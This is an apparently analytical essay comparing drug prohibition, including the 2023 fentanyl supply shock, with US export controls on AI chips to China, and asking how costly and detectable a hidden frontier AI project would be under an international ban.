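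### The fall in fentanyl deaths

American deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold in 15 years and peaked at 76,000 in 2023, according to *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Reuter and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026). The trend reversed in mid-2023, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate had fallen by over a third. The article suggests that a major disruption in the fentanyl trade caused the decline, and that Chinese government action may have caused the disruption.

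The researchers couldn't observe the trade directly, so they combined several indirect measures, which the Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026) describes. The purity of fentanyl samples tested by the DEA dropped around the time deaths began to fall, and the amount seized fell as well. Fewer seizures could mean less police effort, but that doesn't explain why the fentanyl became weaker. Reddit posts about fentanyl shortages also jumped in mid-2023.

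The fourth piece of evidence comes from Canada, where deaths began to fall at about the same time. Canada has relied more on public health measures, including supervised places to use drugs, so a change in American policy can't easily explain the decline in both countries. But criminal groups in both countries depend on ingredients from China. Jonathan Caulkins, who co-wrote the study, called the parallel striking for this reason.

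None of these measures would be convincing on its own. *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction*, an article in Filter, a magazine that favours harm reduction, points out that people who post in a fentanyl forum don't represent all users, which Vangelov and colleagues accept. It also argues that lower purity doesn't prove lower supply, since dealers might be selling just as many bags with less fentanyl in each. Lower purity indeed doesn't show that dealers are selling fewer bags, but dealers who run short of fentanyl would be expected to put less in each one. Either way, the purity-adjusted price has risen.

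### Whether China caused it

China restricted fentanyl-related drugs during the first Trump administration. Mexican groups responded by making fentanyl themselves from Chinese ingredients, so production moved but did not end. Later controls targeted the ingredients. Before a summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023, the United States and China agreed on a joint crackdown on Chinese chemical suppliers. Chinese authorities then arrested about 300 people and moved to restrict about 55 more substances. The Chinese embassy told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the government had shut down 286 companies and removed about 160,000 advertisements between October 2023 and August 2025. The DEA has reported that some Chinese suppliers are now wary of foreign customers.

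The dates don't fit well, though, because deaths began to fall in mid-2023, several months before the summit. Keith Humphreys, another co-author, suggests that China may have started its crackdown before announcing it. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution doubts this, because relations between the two governments were poor at the time and China would have wanted to publicise any help it was giving. Her objection is a good one, and the claim of a secret crackdown is difficult to test. An employee of a chemical manufacturer in Hubei province also said that selling controlled chemicals abroad was still not much trouble, although the company now sold only small amounts.

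Mexico may also have contributed. It tightened its port controls and its monitoring of chemical imports, and *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), from the University of Virginia's NSDPI, links these reforms to a visible decline in shipments of ingredients. That count omits mislabeled and rerouted shipments, so the true decline may be smaller.

The evidence that a disruption occurred is therefore stronger than the evidence for its cause. Vangelov and colleagues distinguish the two, describing the disruption only as "possibly tied to Chinese government actions", but some news coverage was less careful about the distinction.

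### Other reasons for fewer deaths

The United States also spent billions on addiction treatment and on naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The researchers agree that these measures saved lives, but don't think they can explain why deaths fell so sharply in both countries while fentanyl became weaker.

Nabarun Dasgupta, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, objects that deaths fell in some parts of the country earlier than in others, and that the most populous states can dominate the national figures. Where deaths were already falling well before mid-2023, something other than a shortage must have started the decline, though a shortage might reach some regions sooner if distributors elsewhere had larger stocks. Dasgupta also says that fewer people are starting to use fentanyl, and that many existing users have cut back or no longer use it when they are alone.

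Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal have a different explanation, according to a summary by a writer for the Cato Institute. They argue that the pandemic pushed overdose deaths above their long-term trend by disrupting treatment, jobs and social life. Deaths would then have fallen as these disruptions eased. The pandemic may also have killed many of the people at highest risk, leaving fewer likely to die in the following years. Burke and Jalal don't rule out a fentanyl shortage as well.

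This theory explains the Canadian evidence better than the others do, because Canada had a pandemic too. It explains the drop in purity less well, because with fewer users, dealers would have more fentanyl than they could sell and no obvious reason to dilute it. A shortage probably contributed heavily to the fall in deaths, with safer habits, naloxone and the end of the pandemic adding to it. Nobody has worked out how much each one contributed.

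### Comparing the two shocks

The methamphetamine shortage of 1995 was deeper and shorter than the fentanyl shortage. Purity fell by more than three-quarters and hospital admissions by half, but 18 months later both were close to their old levels. Fentanyl deaths were still falling 18 months after their decline began. Synthetic opioids killed an estimated 49,241 Americans in 2024, about 27,000 fewer than in 2023.

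The fall then continued. Overdose deaths from all drugs peaked at 107,941 in 2022. Filter cites two official counts, 73,690 for the year to April 2025 and 67,376 for the year to May 2025. Both are provisional and may rise as late reports arrive. In 2026 the Cato Institute, which is sceptical of the theory about China, described deaths as still falling.

So the decline had lasted almost two years by May 2025. According to Maryland Today's *Study*, from the university where Vangelov and Reuter work, experts had expected a faster recovery, based on earlier shortages and on producers' continued access to other chemicals and methods. The decline may have lasted longer because China kept closing companies for nearly two years, whereas the American closures of 1995 happened all at once. If so, the fentanyl case resembles Mexico after 2005, where new restrictions came before the market could fully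 adapt to the old ones.

But if naloxone and safer habits account for part of the decline in deaths, deaths could stay low after the supply has recovered. Purity is a better guide to how long the shortage lasts, because neither naloxone nor caution among users affects it directly. Tracking purity would require the government to publish regular, detailed figures, but Midgette and Reuter (2024) complain that it no longer gives researchers access to its main record of drug prices and purity.

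Even purity could be a misleading measure if sellers move to another drug. The Cato Institute's writer expects suppliers in India, Myanmar and elsewhere to replace Chinese ones, and notes that laboratories are already finding more nitazenes, a family of strong opioids made from different ingredients. If sellers switched to nitazenes, fentanyl could remain weak and scarce while the overall supply of dangerous opioids recovered. Vangelov and colleagues themselves warn against assuming the reductions will last much longer.

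## US limits on AI chip sales to China

Training and running advanced AI systems takes a lot of computing power, or compute. Most of it comes from specialised chips that only a few firms can design or make. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best of these chips to China. Smugglers had probably supplied about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, but China still had only about an eighth as much as the big American cloud companies. In late 2025 smuggled servers cost little more than legal ones. A year later, after several prosecutions and new rules, sellers in China were asking five to six times the American price.

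The US limits on AI chip sales to China come closer than any other policy to a ban on the inputs to AI development, but AI development itself is still legal in both countries. Buyers in most of the world can still get the chips, so smugglers can divert them from an enormous legal trade, and reselling them inside China breaks no Chinese law. The limits are therefore evidence of how well one government can keep a product from foreign buyers who face no punishment at home, but not of what would happen if developers themselves risked prison or if factories stopped making the chips.

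### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the first rule on October 7, 2022. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could still sell China models that fell just below the limits, such as the H800. A year later, the agency's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to those chips.

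Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US government began to require a licence for them in April 2025. The US lifted this restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, its second-most advanced chip, in return for a 25% fee, as Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025) reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. Officials would consider each application individually instead of refusing by default, and shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the amount shipped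 to American customers.

Few H200s seem to have arrived in China. By May 2026 the US government had approved 879,000 H200s and similar AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that none had been delivered by May and that in July an official described shipments as very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s there, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

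Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also legally rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. A new rule now requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of compute (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

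### What smuggled chips cost

The best price evidence comes from journalists who interviewed traders. The Financial Times investigated the market in mid-2025 (Wu and Olcott 2025, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*), and Reuters did so in April 2026 (published in The Standard as *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*). Later prices come from Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* and Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026). The B200 and B300 are newer and faster than the H200, and a B300 server holds eight chips.

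| Date | Product | Price in China | Price in the US | Chinese price as a multiple of the US price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2025 | B200 rack | 3–3.5 million yuan | Not given | About 1.5 |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | About 4 million yuan ($570,000–590,000) | $500,000 | 1.1–1.2 |
| April 2026 | B300 server | About 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 |
| Mid-2026 | B300 server | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000–550,000 | 2.0–2.8 |
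| November 2026 | B300 server | Up to $3.4 million | Not given | 5–6 |

The low premium in late 2025 suggests weak enforcement. In Becker and colleagues' formula, part of the black-market price covers the cost of seized goods. If the whole premium, at most 18%, went to that cost, smugglers would have bought 1.18 servers for each one they delivered, and the authorities would have stopped about 15% of shipments. The true share was probably lower, because the premium also had to cover brokers' fees and compensate smugglers for the risk of prison.

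Supply also seems to have been plentiful. When B200 racks first reached China in 2025, they sold for over 4 million yuan, and the price then fell even though the US had just tightened its rules. Demand for smuggled chips may have been weaker too, since companies could rent compute abroad and, from December, could hope to buy H200s legally.

Traders told Reuters that prices rose sharply in 2026 because suppliers were frightened after American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March. But demand was rising too. Three large Chinese AI developers reported that use of their models had grown as much as six- or sevenfold since December, and B300 prices had risen 10% even in the United States. Smaller products also became more expensive in China. A workstation card that cost about 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 later sold for as much as 130,000.

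The November prices need more caution. Ferreira describes the servers as easy to find, but *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that gives a price of $3 million, says resellers in Shenzhen had run out and were offering older chips. The asking price for a server that nobody can deliver may be well above what buyers have actually paid.

Even if buyers paid only the mid-2026 price, the change in price is striking, because tougher enforcement has had little visible effect on prices in established drug markets. The change may not last, since methamphetamine prices quickly returned to normal after the 1995 shortage.

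Rental prices also diverged, though by much less. By 方's account, B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10% in about two weeks after the November rule, while American rents fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. In April, one-year rentals in China had reached 190,000 yuan a month. If that was for a whole server running day and night, it comes to about $4.65 per chip per hour, less than the American price in October. The dates and probably the contracts differ, so this doesn't prove that renting was cheaper in China, but it suggests that rents had risen much less than purchase prices.

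### How many chips smugglers moved

Large-scale smuggling took more than a year to develop. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of controlled chips into China in 2023, or at most a few thousand (CNAS (2023)). In *Written Testimony* to a House committee in 2025, Allen said there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. The timing makes sense because Chinese companies could until then legally buy chips almost as good as the banned ones. Allen also described eight smuggling networks that had each made deals worth more than $100 million.

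CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. The range is very wide because journalists had counted dozens of sellers but seen the sales of only a few.

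Using sales contracts, company filings and interviews, the Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the April 2025 restrictions. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips.

Epoch's own estimate covers everything up to the end of 2025. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could perform as many operations per second. Its median is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It averages two calculations:

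- The first adds up the chips in indictments and news investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then allows for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The median is about 530,000.
- The second follows the CNAS method and extends it to 2025. The median is about 700,000.

Both depend on guesses. Two alleged schemes, involving Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch assumes that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, a detection rate of 80% would imply that about 350,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, while 10% would imply 2.8 million. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000, but his figure also builds on the CNAS work, so it is not fully independent support.

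Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Financial Times and Supermicro cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 140,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap could come from ordinary servers or careless records, but a figure of that size for a single route makes a total of several hundred thousand believable.

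By Epoch's median estimates, smugglers moved 169,000 chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. The total compute in those chips grew faster, tripling from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, because smugglers had switched to newer models. The iron law of prohibition predicts this shift, since a B200 is far more powerful than an H100 but takes little more effort to hide. But legal buyers were switching to the same chips, so the controls may have played no part in the shift.

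### Prosecutions and violence

The largest American case concerns Supermicro. Prosecutors say that three men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of them went to China, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). One defendant pleaded guilty in November 2026, Supermicro's co-founder pleaded not guilty, and the third remains at large (EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026)). In October 2026 prosecutors accused another Californian businessman of smuggling more than $300 million of servers. He faces up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

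*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal 2026) adds up four cases with eleven defendants. If one of these is the Supermicro case, the total must include only the $510 million from that case. At Supermicro's prices, $974 million would buy about 55,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 8% of Epoch's median estimate. So court cases cover only a small part of the suspected trade, and most of the allegations have yet to go to trial.

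The charges Faisal lists are for export-control offences, smuggling and money laundering. None are for violence, but this is weak evidence that the trade is peaceful, because the American cases concern exporters and brokers and would probably not cover a violent dispute between resellers in China.

The chip trade is probably less violent than the drug trade. Because resale is legal in China, sellers can advertise, sign contracts and presumably sue a customer who doesn't pay. Buyers are often companies that order hundreds of chips at a time, so sellers have no street territory to fight over. Nobody seems to have tested whether these differences have kept the trade peaceful.

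### How far China fell behind

Epoch's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.9 million, 35% of it smuggled. The smuggled share is 19% under the low estimate and 57% under the high one.

Smuggling considerably narrowed the gap in computing power between China and American companies but did not come close to closing it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which uses Epoch's data, puts the main US cloud providers' total at about 16 million H100-equivalents, or 80% of the world total. China's 1.9 million is roughly an eighth of that. The fraction would be about a thirteenth without smuggled chips and about a sixth with Epoch's highest estimate.

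The figures above, which are in H100-equivalents, probably understate how useful China's legal chips were, and so overstate the share that smugglers supplied. The legal H20 performs few operations per second but has fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. That is why Chinese buyers paid about $80,000 per H100-equivalent for H20s, against about $23,000 for the smuggled chips in the Financial Times investigation.

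The gap doesn't measure the effect of the controls either, since American companies might have bought more chips than Chinese ones in any case. The licence applications are better evidence of unmet demand. In six months, companies applied to ship 3.4 million H200s and similar chips to China, each at least as fast as an H100. That is almost twice China's stock at the end of 2025 and about seven times what Epoch estimates smugglers delivered that year. Some applicants may have asked for more than they needed because they expected to receive only part of it. Even so, smuggling probably could not have met most of the demand.

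### Domestic chips and rented compute

Chinese companies can also buy chips made in China. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says Nvidia had 90% of the Chinese market before the controls. By April 2026 its share had fallen to 55%, according to The Standard, although the two sources may measure the market differently.

Chinese factories produced far too few chips to replace the lost imports. Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025. Others expected it to make only 200,000 of one model, while American companies planned to deploy 14 million AI processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. Epoch adds that the Ascend chips had many defects and were spread across many developers, which makes it hard to gather enough for a very large training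 run.

Supporters of chip sales argue that the controls encourage Chinese companies to catch up. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, the United States would have lost. Stewart Baker, a former national security official, replied that China would try to build its own chip industry whatever the United States sold it. China's restrictions on the H20 support Baker's view, because they held back sales the United States had just allowed.

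Scarcity still seems to have affected the timing. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reports that some of China's biggest technology companies were scrambling for Huawei chips in April 2026, when smuggled servers became expensive. They had another motive, since a new AI model had just suggested that the chips performed very well. By December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to domestic suppliers. Methamphetamine producers switched ingredients within months, but a chip industry needs years to expand, and the United States also restricts the machines that Chinese factories would need.

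Renting abroad was much quicker and may have been the largest substitute. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount Chinese companies could have been renting at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The low figure is about equal to Epoch's median estimate for smuggling, and the high figure is almost five times China's own stock. Both figures are limits on what was possible, and the amount companies actually rented is unknown. The comparison with American cloud companies is therefore a poor guide to how much compute Chinese developers could use before November 2026.

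### DeepSeek and the effect of scarcity

Developers can also use fewer chips by training models more efficiently. The usual example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, DeepSeek said that the final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which would cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. These figures exclude earlier research and experiments. Many commentators concluded that the American controls had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

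Some of DeepSeek's work looks like a response to the controls. To comply with the 2022 rule, Nvidia made H800s exchange data with one another more slowly than H100s do. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software to work around the delay, which a company with H100s would have had less reason to do. But much of the model's low cost also comes from methods that save compute on any chip, such as using only about one-eighteenth of its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) for each piece of text. American companies wanted those savings too.

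Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly what the industry's normal rate of progress would predict. He thought the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. He wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet seven to ten months before V3, for a few tens of millions of dollars. If Sonnet cost $30 million, at that rate an equally good model would have cost between $9.4 million and $13.4 million by the time DeepSeek trained V3. DeepSeek's figure is roughly half that, but Amodei also considered V3 the weaker model, which would account for some of the difference.

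Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports the controls, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's costs. His argument is still more convincing than the claim that chip scarcity led to V3's low cost, because the trend he describes would explain most of it. Scarcity could even have slowed DeepSeek down, since researchers need compute to test new methods. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Faster improvement at Chinese companies than at American ones after 2022 would be better evidence for the scarcity claim, but a single model can't show that.

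Efficiency gains make it harder to set a useful limit on compute, whatever caused them. The November 2026 rule lets a Chinese company rent the equivalent of about 750 H100s abroad before the data centre's chips need a licence. With that many chips, the company could repeat DeepSeek V3's final training run in about five months.

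## Whether a ban would make AI development dearer and smaller

Illegal alcohol and drugs have many producers, who need little equipment and can usually find another supplier or ingredient. Frontier AI development, the training of the most capable models, has few producers, who need an enormous amount of equipment and depend on a handful of suppliers for essential parts. So there is a good case that a ban would shrink frontier development more than earlier bans shrank drinking or drug use. That case weakens over time, because training a model of a given ability takes less compute each year.

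| Case | Producers or sellers | Fixed equipment | Ease of hiding | Suppliers of key inputs | Ease of substitution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alcohol | Very many, including households | A still or a barrel | Easy, though beer is bulky | Very many | Easy: homemade, smuggled or industrial alcohol |
| Cocaine and heroin | Many farmers and dealers | Little | Easy | Many farms | Moderate: crops are hard to relocate, but smuggling routes change |
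| Methamphetamine | Many small laboratories, later fewer large ones | A laboratory | Fairly easy | About nine factories for the main ingredients | Easy: cold medicines, imports, other ingredients |
| Fentanyl | Few chemists at first, then many more | A laboratory | Very easy | Many chemical companies | Easy: other ingredients and other opioids |
| AI chips smuggled to China | Several large networks and many resellers | None for the smuggler | Fairly easy | One leading chip designer | Slow for Chinese chips, quick for renting abroad |
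| Frontier AI development | A few companies | Data centres costing tens of billions of dollars | Hard at present | One to three for several key parts | Slow for chips, but better algorithms reduce the number needed |

Methamphetamine comes closest to AI in having few input suppliers, yet its market recovered from the 1995 shortage because producers found other sources, such as local pharmacies. A developer without advanced chips has no similar alternative. Smugglers brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China, but they got them from a large legal trade that a ban covering most countries would shrink.

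### Money, chips and electricity

The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. In that study, hardware made up 47–67% of development costs, research staff 29–49% and energy only 2–6%.

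The final training run is a small part of the cost of AI development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only a tenth of this went on the final runs of the models it released. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and other research. Spending has grown quickly since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though this presumably includes the cost of running models for customers.

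The largest AI data centre in November 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic, could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch expects about one in five of its estimates to be off by a factor of more than 1.4. A typical 1,000-megawatt site costs $38 billion up front. Epoch expected the biggest sites to reach the computing power of 0.8 to 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in mid-2026, about half of what it estimates all of China had at the end of 2025. The record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

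A single training run doesn't need a whole site. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips. At about one kilowatt per chip, they would draw 10 to 100 megawatts. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to AI development.

Very few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the specialised packaging that AI chips need. The fast memory comes from three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature, so a secret factory for frontier chips is unlikely soon.

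Chips already in use would be harder to control. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million would still be unaccounted for after more tracing, enough in principle for ten hidden projects of 100,000 chips each.

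### What a hidden developer would lose

Drug dealers who work by hand to avoid having equipment seized can still make their product. But a frontier developer has no manual alternative to a data centre, so it would have to risk losing very expensive equipment or settle for a much weaker model.

Satellites can usually reveal a data centre of 10 megawatts or more, mainly because of its cooling equipment. A building of about 2,000 square metres could hold 10,000 H100s, but it would need large cooling towers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have them. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, but the sample was very small and included no disguised sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might hide even 100,000 chips, though with difficulty.

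A developer could also spread a training run over many small sites, the closest equivalent to the drug trade's scattered workshops. Barnett notes that leading AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to distribute training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this a growing problem for inspectors, but notes that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records could help expose them. More sites would also mean more landlords, technicians and network traffic.

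A developer working in secret would also lose most of its customers. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a model that costs $1 billion to train works out at $100 per customer with ten million customers, but $1 million per customer with a thousand. A drug dealer can avoid this problem by buying only as much as he expects to sell.

A hidden developer would also lose outside investors. According to Epoch, five large technology companies' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. If companies of that size need outside money or savings to keep building, a developer that can't issue shares or bonds would struggle to keep up. It couldn't recruit openly either. Barnett argues that so few researchers can advance the frontier that others might notice if a secret programme hired many of them.

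Most of the reduction would probably come from companies that obeyed the law. Most legal brewers also closed or left the trade in 1920, but bootleggers with modest equipment could replace them. Some proposals would also leave customers a legal alternative. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would stop large training runs but let people keep using existing models. Those models could reduce demand for secretly trained ones, as legal electronic cigarettes might reduce demand for illegal menthol cigarettes.

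### The price of a hidden project

The formula that Becker and colleagues developed for drugs gives a rough idea of what hiding would cost:

price = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF

Suppose a project costs $1 billion when it is legal (c), hiding it costs another $1 billion (A), and discovery brings a penalty equivalent to $1 billion (F) on top of the lost investment. θ is again the odds of discovery. All three figures are invented.

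| Chance of discovery | Odds (θ) | Cost per completed project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.11 | $2.3 billion |
| 50% | 1 | $5 billion |
| 90% | 9 | $29 billion |

If each project has a 50% chance of failing, developers have to start two, on average, for every one they finish. The two projects cost $4 billion together, and developers pay a $1 billion penalty for the one that fails.

A fivefold increase is within the range of estimates for cocaine, so the example doesn't show that a ban would raise AI costs by a larger factor than prohibition raises drug prices. But cocaine users pay the higher price a gram at a time, while a hidden AI project would need $2 billion before anybody knew whether it would succeed. Few private groups could raise that much in secret.

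In this example, a higher chance of detection raises the cost much more than a higher penalty does. Starting from a 10% chance of detection, doubling the penalty adds $0.1 billion, while raising the chance to 50% adds $2.7 billion.

The example may understate what a developer stands to lose. Epoch's estimates of training costs include only the value that the chips lose during a run, but the authorities would seize the chips themselves. If the seizure adds $3 billion to the penalty, the cost rises to $8 billion at a 50% chance of discovery and $2.7 billion at 10%. The $1 billion might also cover only the final run, and the experiments before it might cost several times as much.

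Becker and colleagues assume that many sellers compete and keep producing, so that their gains and losses average out, but a hidden AI project might happen only once. At a 50% chance of discovery, its backers either get a model for $2 billion or lose $3 billion. The $5 billion is therefore what the model must be worth for them to break even on average, not a price anybody would charge. The formula also cannot predict how many projects a ban would prevent, because nobody has estimated the elasticity of demand for secretly trained models.

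Higher costs are a much weaker reason to expect governments to stop developing AI than to expect companies to. A state that hides a project from other states can fund it from taxes and doesn't have to fear its own police. It might also think the model is worth far more than $29 billion. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. A government that agreed with him would not want the model at any price. But a government that expected to control it, or feared that a rival was about to build one, might pay almost anything.

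### How fast the compute requirement falls

The main objection is that a ban aimed at large data centres will stop working once developers no longer need them. For years, better algorithms have quickly reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found that this requirement halved every eight months, a 2.83-fold reduction each year.

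Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about 6 times for modern models. Barnett cites figures from 3 to 60. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli combines four estimates into a central figure equivalent to 2.5 times a year, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5. But Tadepalli relies most on an estimate that measures the compute needed to run a model, while a ban on training depends on the compute needed to train one.

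The estimates differ partly because researchers can't observe efficiency directly and have to compare models that also differ in size, data and purpose. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar amounts of compute and found yearly improvements of between 0.1 and 1.6 units on its capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

Small projects may also benefit less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as models get larger: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. This conclusion is extrapolated from experiments, but if it is right, a hidden project with few chips would save less than a company with a huge data centre.

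Small differences in the yearly rate have large effects over time. The table starts with a training run that needs 100,000 chips and assumes that the run always takes the same amount of time. Satellites stop being reliable below roughly 10,000 chips.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time until 10,000 chips are enough | Time until eight chips are enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 13.6 years |
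| 3 times | 2.1 years | 8.6 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 5.3 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2.3 years |

Better chips would shorten these times. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year.

Smaller projects are also easier to hide. Suppose that efficiency gains cut the legal cost and the cost of concealment in the earlier example to $0.1 billion each, and that the chance of discovery falls from 50% to 10%. A completed project then costs about $0.33 billion instead of $5 billion. That is still more than three times the legal cost, but many more groups could afford it.

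A limit on hardware alone would slow progress without stopping it. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from more investment and 3 times from better algorithms, for a total of about 11 times a year. Freezing hardware and investment would still leave the threefold gain from algorithms, if research continued at the same pace.

These calculations all describe how soon developers could repeat what a large run can already do. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. If it takes far more than any current run, the barrier would last longer. Epoch points out that a competitor who learns what works from the leading companies can copy them at a fraction of the cost. Under an effective ban, the leaders would have stopped, so a hidden project trying to go further would have to pay for its own failed experiments.

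### The eight-chip limit and the research ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that the compute barrier won't last, and they would widen the ban for that reason. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, they suggest that nobody should own more than about eight H100s without monitoring. They don't claim to know that nine would be dangerous, but they would rather hamper some interesting projects with a limit set too low than risk human extinction with one set too high.

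By their figures, nine H100s cost at least $270,000, so the limit would affect universities and small companies but not ordinary computer owners. Scher and colleagues would allow 16 H100s outside monitored sites, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Their draft treaty also prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval for any above 10²². Koopmanschap and Barten list three other proposals, with ceilings ten to a thousand times as high. Scher and colleagues set theirs low because nobody knows where the danger begins. The DeepSeek-R1 model, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, would have exceeded it.

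Eight chips are very few by current standards. DeepSeek V3's final training run would have taken eight similar chips 40 years. But if the compute needed to train an equally good model fell threefold each year, after three years eight such chips could do it in about 18 months.

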